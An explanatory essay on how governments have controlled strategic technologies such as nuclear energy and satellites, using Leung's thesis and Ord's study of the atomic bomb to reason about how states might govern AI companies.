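# Historical comparisons of state and firm control over strategic technologies as evidence for AI governance

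## What it means for a state to control a technology

State control of a technology is a government's power to decide who may develop, own, sell, publish or use it. Governments have used that power to very different degrees. After the Second World War, the United States kept nuclear technology under direct government control, paid private companies to build its rockets, and left most of biotechnology to universities and drug firms. Since the late 2010s, researchers who study the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) have used histories like these to ask what determines whether a government leaves a technology to firms or takes it over when the technology matters greatly for both wealth and war.

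The fullest attempt at an answer is Leung's (2019) Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, which uses a model built from three American cases to predict what would happen to AI. She expected the government's control to grow through tools such as export controls, which require official permission to send goods, software or knowledge abroad.

### Ownership and control

Nationalisation, the transfer of a firm or its assets into state ownership, is the most visible way to take a technology out of private hands. It is a poor measure of control, because a government can own a firm without controlling its technology and can also control technology that private firms own.

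In early 2026 the US military and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disagreed over how the military could use them. Anthropic had put Claude into classified government systems but prohibited its use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reportedly objected. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the military's position is that a vendor should have no veto over lawful uses. This was a dispute about control of the technology, even though it involved no change in the company's ownership. In the essay's account, control depends on who holds the models, who may release them, who gets access and who has the final say over their use, and formal seizure of the company is only its most extreme form.

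Owning part of a company can give a state less control over its technology than regulating it does. In 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, with no seat on the board. That stake gives it less say over where Intel's chips end up than its export rules do.

Most people misunderstand China's control of AI, according to The Cairo Review. Beijing has far more power over its companies than Washington has, yet China's leading AI developers are private or nearly so. The government steers them through model registration, cybersecurity reviews, the allocation of computing power and Communist Party channels. These tools give it little need to own the firms. Ownership could also drive away a developer's best engineers or slow its work to satisfy a ministry, and the developer could then fall behind even with privileged access to state computers. In the United States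 the obstacles are more legal, since a takeover would raise questions of compensation, intellectual property, liability and constitutional power that no court would settle quickly.

None of this is unique to AI. Leung recounts that the economist Raymond Vernon warned in 1971 that multinational companies were outgrowing the governments meant to oversee them. Looking back later on a decade that included a spate of nationalisations, Vernon found that governments had mostly come to prefer indirect arrangements, such as passing some of a company's equity to favoured local investors or letting a multinational manage a property under contract without formally owning it.

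### The forms of control, from weakest to strongest

The table below orders nine forms of control by how much each leaves for a private firm to decide.

| Form of control | What the government decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Funding with conditions | What people who take its money may do | From 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made the laboratories it funded follow safety rules for gene-splicing. |
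| Being the main customer | What firms find worth making | In 1993 the Pentagon urged its suppliers to merge, during a wave of defence mergers that Leung puts at $55 billion. |
| Standards | Which designs count as acceptable | In 1977 the US government adopted an official cipher, the Data Encryption Standard, and banks took it up too. |
| Licensing | Who may carry on the activity | Since 1984 American companies have needed a federal licence to launch a satellite. |
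| Export control | Who abroad may have the technology | For most of the 1990s American firms needed permission to sell strong encryption abroad. |
| Secrecy orders | Who may publish or learn of it | Under a 1951 law the US government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. |
| Compulsory production | What private factories make, and for whom first | In 1942 the War Production Board stopped American carmakers from building civilian cars. |
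| Legal monopoly | That nobody else may do it | From 1946 American law barred private ownership of the material that fuels reactors and bombs. |
| State ownership | Everything an owner decides | In 1971 the British government took over the aero-engine business of Rolls-Royce when the company collapsed. |

The order is approximate. A firm can refuse government funding or contracts if it can do without the money. Licensing and the forms of control listed after it are legally binding, so a firm that ignores them commits an offence. Standards fall in between because they are formally voluntary but hard to avoid once the government buys only products that comply.

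The same form of control constrains some firms more than others. A defence contractor with one big customer has to listen to it. The most innovative American companies, by contrast, drew less than 2% of their 2016 sales from the Defense Department, according to government auditors' figures cited by Leung.

The same form of control, such as funding, can also be stronger at one time than at another. In the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, paid for much of American AI research and asked for almost nothing in return. Allen Newell, one of the field's founders, later said of the money that "we did what we thought was right with it". In the defence authorisation for 1970, Congress limited the Pentagon to research with a direct and apparent military use, and in the following years the Pentagon's support for basic research fell substantially.

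Of the two strongest forms of control, ownership ranks above legal monopoly because it gives a government more power over the thing owned. A government with a monopoly can still hire private contractors to do the work. But a monopoly reaches further across an industry, because a government that owns one firm may leave that firm's rivals free. Britain, for example, did nothing to stop American companies from selling jet engines.

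Compulsory production can give a state extensive control over industry while it owns very little. The War Production Board, the agency that directed American industry in the Second World War, pressed the country's largest companies into war work, and defence grew from about 3% of the economy in the 1930s to roughly 40%. The companies stayed private and returned to commercial markets afterwards. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry to serve national defence, preserved a version of this power through the Cold War and after. In 2023 President Biden used the same law for a much milder measure, requiring developers of powerful AI models to share safety-test results with the government. This reporting duty is weaker than anything in the table because it leaves every decision with the firm, but officials can learn from the results where a stronger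 measure might be worthwhile.

### Strategic, general purpose and dual use

A technology is *strategic*, in Leung's sense, when it promises great economic value and has a substantial effect on national security. Satellites, for example, carry television and telephone calls, and during the Cold War they photographed Soviet missile sites. The security effect can be new military power or a new danger to the public, and either is enough to involve the government. Developers must also be able to capture the economic value. Roads make a country richer, but whoever builds them collects little of the gain. Private firms therefore don't have much incentive to build them on their own initiative, and the state and firms don't compete for control.

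A *general purpose* technology has uses across most of the economy. Electricity, the standard example, lit houses, then ran factories, and each use prompted further inventions. This affects control because firms can find customers almost anywhere and so don't depend on government purchases. Scientists also remain important long after the first products reach the market, because new uses keep requiring new research.

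*Dual use* has two meanings that people often confuse. In the older sense, a technology has both civilian and military uses, as a rocket can carry a weather satellite or a warhead. In the broader sense, a technology can do both good and harm, whoever uses it. For example, the laboratory methods that help make a vaccine may also help make a virus more dangerous. The difference matters because a government may want to buy rockets as well as keep them from its enemies, whereas its role with dangerous viruses is mostly to prevent harm.

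A technology can have some of these properties without the others. Nuclear technology is strategic and dual use but fairly narrow, used mainly for power, weapons and medical isotopes. Leung calls a technology that is both strategic and widely applicable a *strategic general purpose technology*, and counts AI as one. Control is more expensive when a technology has many uses. A rule on missile parts affects a handful of companies, whereas a rule on computer chips can affect every industry that uses computers.

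### State, firms and researchers

Leung's model has three actors, which are also useful for describing the other histories. The state, meaning the national government, wants economic growth, military strength and protection from the technology's dangers, and these aims often conflict. Firms want profit, and are interested in military uses to the extent that the military pays for them. Researchers want to do research, motivated by a mix of curiosity, prestige and money, and most expect to publish freely. Only the state can change the law. Firms are best at turning discoveries into products. Researchers have expertise, which matters most early on, and can claim to speak for the public, which companies rarely can.

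The boundaries between the three are not always clear. Leung defines researchers as people in universities and non-profit institutions, yet the AI researchers whose protests she describes worked for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Whether their pressure counts as the influence of researchers or of employees affects her prediction that researchers will lose influence. Firms also do not always unite against the state. In June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and public reporting cited by The Cairo Review suggests that it was Amazon's cloud business that warned officials about a way around the model's safeguards.

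### Why AI raised the question around 2018

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. American officials and journalists began to write about an arms race. Leung notes that a Google search for "AI arms race" would have returned fewer than 300 results before 2016, but returned over 50,000 by the time of her thesis. Also in July 2017, Harvard's Belfer Center published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, an early comparison of AI with nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology. Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote it for the director of IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, according to Defense & Aerospace Report's *Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs* (2017).

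The comparisons were uncomfortable because the leading developers were private companies that sold all over the world. Leung reports that Amazon spent $16.1 billion on research and development in 2017 and Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $13.9 billion, while the 2019 federal budget included $5.3 billion for autonomous and unmanned systems. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the company totals cover all of their research and the federal figure covers one field at three agencies. The whole federal research budget was well over $100 billion a year. A longer series that she cites is better evidence of the trend. In it, the Defense Department's share of American research and development spending fell from 40% in 1987 to less than 20% in 2013.

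The gap between corporate and federal spending has since become very large. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI data centres (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Federal agencies committed a little over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, the government's programme for using AI in science (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The government has other AI contracts as well, but Alphabet alone spent $51.4 billion in a single quarter (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

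Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1970s about what a gap like this means. One camp, which included the British political economist Susan Strange, held that markets had become the masters of governments. The other, in which Leung places the political scientist Daniel Drezner, held that states hand tasks to private firms because it suits them and can take those tasks back. The table may help narrow the disagreement. A government that spends far less than the companies has lost much of its leverage as funder and customer, but it keeps its full authority to license, forbid exports or impose secrecy. It is less clear whether it can use that authority well when most of the expertise is in the firms.

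### How a historical comparison serves as evidence

Leung turned to history because there was too little evidence about AI itself in 2019. With this method, a researcher typically picks a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to base a prediction on, and looks for a pattern in it. For instance, the pattern might be that as a technology matures, the government tries harder to stop firms from spreading it abroad. If AI follows that pattern, AI companies should expect tighter export rules. The researcher then waits to see whether the prediction comes true.

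The choice of cases can distort a historical comparison more than any other step. Allen and Chan include nuclear weapons. Leung studies aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, and leaves out nuclear technology because she considers its uses too narrow. Allen and Chan's list makes an outright government monopoly on AI seem possible, while Leung's suggests regulation and export licences. Both choices are defensible, but the answer depends heavily on which one is made. Three or four cases, all from one country in Leung's work, are also too few to turn a pattern into a probability.

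Leung says she started from the existing literature and "general intuition" and refined the model as she worked through the cases, so their match with the model is only modest support for it. Events after July 2019, when she submitted the thesis, are a much better test, provided the predictions are specific enough to be proved wrong. A prediction that names the instrument, such as export controls, is a stronger test than a prediction that AI firms will face more legal restrictions, which is likely to be true of almost any growing industry.

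A historical comparison is most useful when it explains why the government had influence. If the American government shaped early aerospace because it bought nearly everything the industry made, that history should not apply to companies with customers all over the world. If it shaped cryptography by refusing export licences, that history might apply, because a government can refuse a licence without being a big customer. The American government went furthest in controlling nuclear energy, the case on which the two lists disagree.

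## The nuclear monopoly of 1946 and its partial return to firms

Nuclear energy began as university research. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that uranium atoms can split when neutrons hit them, a process physicists named fission. Physicists in several countries then investigated, at first mostly in the open, whether the neutrons from one splitting atom could split others in a chain reaction that would release enormous amounts of energy. Less than eight years after Hahn's discovery, the US government was by law the only owner of the country's bomb material and of nearly all the plants that could make it, and it could imprison people for passing on what they knew about it.

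### From university laboratories to the Army

Scientists tried to control nuclear research before governments did. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the chain reaction in London in 1933, applied for a patent on it, and gave the patent to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, judges that the patent had very few strategic consequences. Szilard had more success in New York, where he persuaded colleagues to withhold papers, including the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi's finding that graphite works well in a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and so relied on heavy water, a rare substance whose main source was a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But a French team refused to withhold its results and in April 1939 published evidence that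 a chain reaction was possible.

Federal funding grew slowly. Private foundations paid for most of the American work in 1939 and 1940, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). The government first provided money in February 1940, and the amount was $6,000. That June President Roosevelt created a research committee under Vannevar Bush, a science administrator, who blocked further publication on uranium and so turned Szilard's voluntary practice into policy. Even so, Ord puts federal spending over the three years to late 1942 at only about $15 million.

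In July 1941 a British committee reported that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb, and that one could be ready in roughly two years. Uranium-235 makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the common form, so separating the two takes huge factories. The alternative was plutonium, an artificial element that forms inside a reactor. Both routes required construction on a scale no university could manage. In mid-1942, with the United States at war, Bush transferred procurement, engineering design and the choice of sites to the Army Corps of Engineers, along with about 60% of the proposed 1943 budget. Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who had overseen building the Pentagon, took command in September. Roosevelt approved full-scale plants in December.

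Contractors ran those plants for the Army. Groves wanted the chemical company DuPont to make plutonium, but its managers thought it unlikely that anyone could mass-produce it by 1945. According to the Nuclear Museum, DuPont's president agreed only after a call from Roosevelt. Critics had called the company a war profiteer after the First World War, so it insisted on a fee of one dollar and gave up the patents. DuPont then built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, Stone & Webster built the electromagnetic plant for separating uranium, Tennessee Eastman operated it, and Union Carbide operated the larger gaseous diffusion plant. The University of California managed Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs.

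Almost everyone on the Manhattan Project worked for a contractor. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found in a once-secret personnel report that contractors had 125,310 employees at the peak, in June 1944. Military personnel numbered several thousand. Workers left so often that about half a million people, or one American in 250, had taken part by August 1945.

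Ord puts the cost up to that month at $1.83 billion, equal to nine days of American war spending. The more familiar figure of $2.2 billion matches the project's monthly accounts only if spending through the end of 1946 is included. About 60% of the money went to Oak Ridge, 20% to Hanford and 4% to Los Alamos.

### Control through patents

The Army could direct its contractors, but it did not automatically own what they invented. The Manhattan District (1946), the Army organisation in charge, reports in its official history that Roosevelt ordered in the summer of 1942 that patents be used as far as possible to control the project. Early contracts had let a company keep the patent on its invention as long as the government got a licence. Officials renegotiated those contracts, with retroactive effect, so that a government officer decided who would own each invention. DuPont and General Electric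 were among the few companies that obtained different terms.

Wellerstein recounts in *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb* that the Manhattan Project's patent lawyers recorded more than 5,600 inventions and prepared some 2,100 secret patent applications. He described the aim to a radio reporter as "a patent monopoly on an entire brand new industry" (WVIA, 2008). Part of the purpose was to stop scientists and contractors from using their patents to influence government policy. Szilard tried to do this with his rights in the first reactors, and Groves told him to sign them over or leave. Documents in UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Manhattan Project* show that his employment lapsed until the two sides reached a patent settlement, and that he later sued for more compensation.

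Claims to the plutonium patents were harder to settle. The Berkeley chemists who discovered plutonium had done most of the basic work before they had a federal contract, so they, their university and the government all claimed the patents. The dispute lasted a decade and ended with a payment of $100,000 to each inventor.

Wellerstein (2008), in *Patenting the bomb*, calls the scheme an ad hoc attempt at legal control. It was weak because a patent lets its owner stop other people from using an invention but not from learning about it, and it would not deter a foreign government that was building a bomb.

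### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

After Japan surrendered, Groves kept running the project for more than a year while Congress argued about what should replace it. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the job to civilians. Section 2 set up the Atomic Energy Commission, with five members whom the president chose and the Senate confirmed. The Act also gave the armed forces a liaison committee. If the committee objected to a Commission decision, the Secretary of War or of the Navy could take the matter to the president.

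Sections 4 and 5 established the monopoly. The Commission became the exclusive owner of all plants that produced "fissionable material", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. Research equipment was exempt if it was too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The Commission also took title to all such material in the country, including any made in the future, and had to compensate the previous owners. It could distribute small amounts to researchers and doctors but kept ownership. Uranium ore was controlled less tightly, but anyone who moved it after it was mined needed a licence.

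Section 4 still allowed the Commission to hire companies to run the government's plants if they accepted frequent inspections and did not subcontract without permission. General Electric took over Hanford from DuPont on these terms in 1946. The Commission made the decisions and owned the product, and private firms continued to supply the managers and most of the workers.

Section 7 let the Commission license civilian uses, but not any activity that produced fissionable material along the way. A reactor that runs on uranium turns some of it into plutonium, so this restriction in effect ruled out private nuclear power stations.

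Section 10 created a new category of secret called "Restricted Data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except for whatever the Commission decided was safe to publish. Ordinarily information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data was secret from the moment it existed, even if a private person had worked it out, and it stayed secret until an official released it. Anyone who passed it on with intent to injure the United States faced up to twenty years in prison or, if the jury recommended it, life imprisonment or death. Passing it on with reason to believe it would harm the country carried up to ten years.

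The courts have barely tested this idea. In 1979 the government obtained a court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the author had pieced together from open sources. Before an appeals court could rule, a newspaper printed similar information and the government dropped the case.

The same section barred exchanges of information with other countries on industrial uses until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards existed. No such safeguards were established, because the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control, failed.

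Section 11 barred patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making fissionable material. Congress revoked existing patents of this kind and promised compensation. Civilian nuclear inventions could still be privately owned, but if the Commission found a patent important enough, it could license others to use the invention for a reasonable royalty. Anyone who invented something useful for weapons had to report it to the Commission, usually within sixty days.

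### How the monopoly loosened

Congress first relaxed the rules with *Public Law 235* (1951), which let the Commission share some restricted data with other nations, subject to conditions. The larger change came in August 1954 with *Public Law 703* (1954), the second Atomic Energy Act. By then the Soviet Union and Britain had their own bombs, and American officials worried that other countries would be first to sell nuclear electricity.

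Under the 1954 Act a company could own and run a reactor if it obtained a construction permit and then an operating licence, which the Commission could later change or revoke. The Commission declassified much of the reactor technology so that firms could use it. The patent on the first reactors, which Fermi and Szilard had applied for in 1944, was issued in May 1955. But the government kept title to the fuel, and power companies had to lease it.

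Few companies hurried to take up the offer. Reactor makers and utilities feared the claims that would follow a serious accident, and insurers would not cover the full risk. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the total liability for one accident at $560 million. Private insurance covered the first $60 million and the government promised the rest. Dresden, the first full-scale privately financed nuclear power station, opened in Illinois in 1960. In 1964 Congress let companies own nuclear fuel as well, but they still had to send their uranium to government plants for enrichment. The government did not sell its enrichment business until 1998.

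The return to firms was therefore slow, and the state had to pay for some of it. It was also partial, because the government still owns the country's nuclear weapons and Restricted Data is still a legal category.

### What made the takeover possible

Four conditions stand out: the country was at war, no company was yet earning money from fission, the essential material was scarce enough to be counted, and the government was the only customer. Because all four held in 1942, it is hard to say how much each one mattered. But some ended sooner than others, and some never applied to every part of the industry.

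War mainly explains the speed of the bomb project and does not explain the monopoly very well. Without the war, the project would probably have stayed close to its 1941 size. Spending rose more than a hundredfold once the government committed itself. According to the Department of Energy's history, wartime secrecy also let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. Fear of a German bomb was enough to drive the project, since the programme American scientists were racing had stopped in 1942. But Congress passed the 1946 Act in peacetime, and Britain and France built their first bombs in state programmes after the war, in 1952 and 1960.

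The lack of an existing market matters more for explaining state ownership. In 1942 there was no nuclear company to buy out and no investor with much to lose, so the state could own the whole industry by building it. Private companies already mined uranium, and Congress left those mines in private hands. It controlled the ore through licences and government purchases, although it reserved the uranium under public land for the state. If companies had also been selling nuclear electricity in 1942, Congress would most likely have licensed reactors too, as it did in 1954 when companies wanted to enter the business. The plutonium patents suggest that buying companies out would have been slow, since the government took a decade to settle with one group of inventors who had no product.

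The third condition, scarcity, made the monopoly enforceable. The Hiroshima bomb used 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, and in 1945 only factories like those at Oak Ridge could produce that much. The government could own all the enriched uranium because it could weigh and guard it. If an ordinary university laboratory had been able to make enough for a bomb, the government would have needed inspectors in laboratories across the country. Congress avoided that task by exempting small research equipment.

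Scarcity can also end. Wartime engineers gave up on enriching uranium with centrifuges, but small teams made them work after the war, and Ord estimates that they are about fifty times as efficient as the other methods. The United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore by 1945, but low-grade ore is too common for that advantage to have lasted.

As the only customer, the government could absorb a mistake that would have ruined a company. The British committee had estimated that a uranium plant would cost $20 million, and the American plants cost more than forty times as much. No private investor would have paid for that overrun in the hope of future electricity sales. But being the only customer did not require government ownership, since the government bought its tanks from private factories. Having a single customer better explains which parts of the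 industry returned to firms. Power stations had other customers and went back to private ownership, while bombs have never had another buyer and remain state property, although contractors still run the laboratories and plants that make them.

### What AI governance writers took from the case

Leung left nuclear technology out of her comparison, but Ord, who wrote his study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers the bomb among the most informative cases for thinking about new transformative technologies. He notes that the world is not on the brink of total war, that technologies such as AI are not weapons, and that companies or open academic groups may lead instead of national programmes. Total war, a weapon and a national programme are roughly the conditions that made the monopoly possible, so his study is weak evidence on whether a government would take over AI, and he makes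 no such forecast. It is much better evidence on what happens inside a project that a government already controls, which is what the recent proposals for an AI "Manhattan Project" would create.

Ord's most pointed lesson is about secrecy. Soviet agents obtained a summary of the British committee's findings in September 1941, about when American scientists were absorbing them, and later received detailed descriptions of the plutonium bomb. Ord reports estimates that this saved the Soviet Union one or two years. He infers that even an AI project with security as tight as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within roughly two months to two years. With rivals so close behind, a leading developer could not count on pausing at the end to make its system safe, and would have to do safety research alongside everything else.

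Ord acknowledges that only the Soviet Union spied this well, with unusual help from communist sympathisers in Britain and America, but he thinks spying would work again anyway. His inference faces another difficulty. Even with the designs, the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949. It was short of uranium, and uranium seized in Germany brought its first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. The American lead came from factories and ore as much as from secrets. Whether Ord's inference carries over to AI depends on what leaks. A rival that learns a training method still needs the computers to use it, but a rival that copies a finished model has the working product, whereas spies could not take a finished bomb from Los Alamos.

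Ord also separates work that needs "insight" from work that needs "grind", meaning steady progress that money and labour can buy. Research was only about 8% of the project's cost, although good physicists were the resource that was hardest to increase with money. In 1942 only the government could pay for the grind, and the war brought it the physicists. In AI, companies now have most of the money and researchers, so a government would have to take both from them or work through them.

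Secrecy also made mistakes harder to catch. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A small group of colleagues calculated that it could not, and nobody outside the project reviewed their work. Ord thinks they were right to check but doubts that the check was good enough. He points to a 1954 hydrogen bomb test that was three times as powerful as predicted because the scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the explosion.

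Ord is most critical of how the government treated its scientists as advisers. In 1941 Roosevelt reserved nuclear policy for a small political committee, and Bush told the physicists not to discuss it. Ord calls this a large mistake, since the scientists had done much of the best thinking about what the weapons would mean. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first telling it the full terms of surrender and giving it a chance to accept them. The petition never reached Truman, and Groves dismissed many of the signers.

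Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis wrote a report on why these scientists failed to influence decisions about the bomb. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews it and accepts a modest version of its thesis, that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they work in. He is not fully convinced by the stronger claim that only decision-makers can reliably affect decisions. Szilard's career gives some support to both. In 1939, while working for no government, he helped bring the possibility of a bomb to Roosevelt's attention and persuaded Fermi not to publish. By 1945 he was working for Groves and could not get a letter to the president.

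## Aerospace, where the state was funder, customer and export licensor

The American government also paid for much of the early work on rockets and satellites, but it did not take ownership of the industry as it had with nuclear energy. Companies such as Boeing, Lockheed and Hughes Aircraft built the hardware and remained privately owned. The government influenced them by funding research, buying much of what they made, controlling access to rockets and deciding what they could sell abroad.

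Leung starts her history of the industry in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. She divides it at the end of the Cold War in 1991 and again at the turn of the century.

### 1957 to 1991: public money and private satellites

The rocket that launched Sputnik was also the first intercontinental missile, so American officials treated the satellite as a military warning. In 1958 Congress created the civilian space agency NASA, and the Pentagon expanded its own missile and spy satellite programmes. About 70% of the satellites launched during the space race were military. Most of the missile money went to companies the government already knew. Sixteen firms dominated American missile-making in 1959, and the six largest were established aircraft manufacturers.

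Communications satellites developed differently because telephone and electronics companies expected to make money from them. In 1959 those companies spent more on space research than NASA did. Hughes paid for the early design of a satellite that would keep pace with the Earth's rotation, then persuaded NASA and the Pentagon to fund the rest. AT&T, the telephone monopoly, built its own satellite, Telstar. But no company had a rocket, so AT&T had to pay NASA to launch Telstar in July 1962.

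Congress debated who should own a worldwide satellite network. One bill would have given it to the telephone companies and another to the government. The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 was a compromise that set up Comsat, a profit-making company with a monopoly on America's international satellite links. Telephone companies and the public each bought half of its shares. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors, the State Department guided its dealings with foreign governments, and NASA launched its satellites at cost.

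AT&T already had a working satellite when the bill for government ownership failed. Congress had faced no such company when it created the government's nuclear monopoly in 1946.

The government kept control of launches for longer. In the 1970s it planned for NASA's Space Shuttle to carry nearly all American satellites, and makers of older rockets began winding down production. The Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984 let private companies apply for launch licences, but few customers would pay their prices while NASA was selling subsidised places on the Shuttle. The market opened only after the Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986 and President Reagan ended the Shuttle's monopoly. In 1988 Congress required launch companies to buy accident insurance and had the government cover larger claims up to a limit, much as it had for nuclear power stations in 1957.

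### 1992 to 2000: American satellites on Chinese rockets

When the Cold War ended, the government cut its space spending and companies looked for other customers. In 1996 worldwide commercial revenue from space exceeded government revenue for the first time, by 53% to 47%. The Pentagon became a customer of commercial satellite operators because its own satellites could not carry all its communications and leasing capacity cost less than building more. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its use of commercial satellites was more than 560% higher than before.

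Companies that sold worldwide also wanted cheap launches, and China offered them. Reagan agreed in 1988 to let American-built satellites fly on China's Long March rockets. After the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, Congress banned such launches but let the president grant exceptions, and Presidents Bush and Clinton repeatedly did so. Clinton imposed new sanctions in August 1993 over Chinese missile sales to Pakistan. Hughes and other companies lobbied hard against the sanctions, and he had lifted them by October 1994.

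The companies also wanted a different licensing office. The State Department runs the munitions list, which treats an item as a weapon regardless of who buys it. The Commerce Department runs a separate list of dual-use goods and gives more weight to trade. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that the two departments shared the licensing of communications satellites from 1992. In 1996 Clinton moved the remaining commercial communications satellites to Commerce.

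That February a Long March rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral had crashed seconds after launch. Insurers wanted an outside review, so engineers from Loral and Hughes helped investigate, and Loral sent the findings to China before the US government had cleared them. Better guidance for a satellite launcher can also make a missile more accurate. The story reached the newspapers in April 1998, and a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox concluded that China's acquisition of American technology had harmed national security.

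Congress responded that autumn by ordering all commercial communications satellites back onto the munitions list. The change took effect on 15 March 1999 (Bureau of Export Administration, *2000 Foreign Policy Report*, 2000). Because Congress had written it into law, no president could reverse it alone. The law also covered satellite parts and applied to sales to allies.

Loral settled for $20 million and Hughes, by then part of Boeing, for $32 million. Each company needed a licence for nearly every future foreign sale, so it had a strong reason to settle with the department that issued them. The government used its licensing power to discipline firms that it did not own and whose income came largely from other customers.

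### What the export rules cost

American satellite makers lost a large share of the world market in these years, although estimates of how much differ widely. Two come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington policy institute, one in Via Satellite's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006) and the other in a later CSIS review. The industry's trade association produced a third, reported by the journalism site Issue Number One, and Leung cites a fourth.

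| Estimate | Earlier American share | Later American share |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, in Via Satellite | 83% on average before 1999 | 50% afterwards |
| CSIS, later review | 63% in 1996–98 | 41% in 2002–05 |
| Trade association, in Issue Number One | 75% in 1995 | 25% in 2005 |
| Leung | 65% in 1997–99 | 40% in 2001–02 |

The trade association had the strongest reason to find a large loss, and its figures are the least reliable. Issue Number One also reported an estimate by the association's members that the rules cost them $20.8 billion in revenue a year. The annual loss on satellites cannot have been that large, because satellite makers worldwide took in less than $10 billion in 1999.

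It is harder to tell how much of the fall the rules caused. The best evidence that they mattered is which customers stopped buying. According to The Space Review, no Chinese operator bought a satellite subject to American export rules after 1999, and all of them turned to European makers. The French company Alcatel doubled its market share between 1998 and 2004, and European makers advertised satellites with no American parts. Telesat Canada bought from a French company in 2003 to avoid licensing trouble with its usual American suppliers. Some foreign governments set contract deadlines that no company waiting for an American licence could meet.

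But part of the decline came too early for the new rules to explain it. Leung reports that the American share of the market for satellite components fell from 90% in 1995 to 56% in 1999. The rules applied for only the last nine months of that period, and a large satellite takes two or three years to build. The whole market was also shrinking. Via Satellite (2000) reported that worldwide manufacturing revenue fell from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion a year later, but could not determine how much of the American loss was due to the controls.

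CSIS's *Preserving America's Strength in Satellite Technology* points out that governments in Europe, Japan, China and India had chosen to build up their own industries, and that the end of the Cold War had pushed Russian companies into the commercial market. Export rules may have encouraged some of those governments, but the governments also had their own military and industrial reasons.

The rules very likely reduced American firms' sales, but nobody has convincingly separated their effect from that of other causes. The clearest effect was the loss of Chinese customers, which Congress intended. Firms also lost Canadian and European customers, which Congress did not intend, but the evidence for this is mostly individual cases.

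The security benefit is just as hard to measure. *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines the episode for lessons about AI. It concludes that controls can delay a determined rival but rarely stop it. They work best when few countries make the key parts, and they weaken as the technology spreads. In testimony to a congressional commission, Pollpeter (2023) credited China's progress in space and missiles to Russian help, long-term planning, generous funding and a better-educated workforce. China put its first astronaut into orbit in 2003, four years after the rules tightened, and nobody knows how much faster it would have progressed with American parts.

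The Pentagon eventually wanted the rules loosened. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, complained in 2010 that they were driving customers and engineers overseas. Weaker American manufacturers could also leave the military more dependent on foreign suppliers. In April 2012 the Defense and State departments proposed moving most communications and remote-sensing satellites back to the Commerce list, though Breaking Defense reported that the proposal left out those with classified parts or especially advanced capabilities. In January 2013 Congress authorised the president to make the change, and most commercial satellites moved in November 2014. The ban on exporting them to China stayed. The stricter regime had lasted more than fifteen years, and ending it took the support of the industry, the Pentagon and Congress.

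### Buying launches as a service, from 2001

Under older space contracts, the government specified a vehicle, paid the contractor's costs plus a fee, and usually owned the result. In the mid-2000s, NASA began paying a fixed price for a delivery instead. The company designed and owned the rocket, and could sell other flights to anyone the law allowed.

SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002, benefited most from this change. DARPA, the Pentagon agency formerly called ARPA, wanted a launch for under $5 million, so it gave SpaceX early support. In 2008, before the company's Falcon 9 rocket had flown, NASA ordered twelve cargo flights to the International Space Station for $1.6 billion. That money kept SpaceX going when it was close to bankruptcy.

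The Pentagon was slower to change. In 2006 it accepted a merger of Boeing's and Lockheed Martin's launch businesses into the United Launch Alliance (ULA), which was its only supplier for major military launches for almost a decade. In 2014 SpaceX sued the Air Force over a large order it had given ULA without competition. They settled in January 2015, and the Air Force approved the Falcon 9 for military launches that May.

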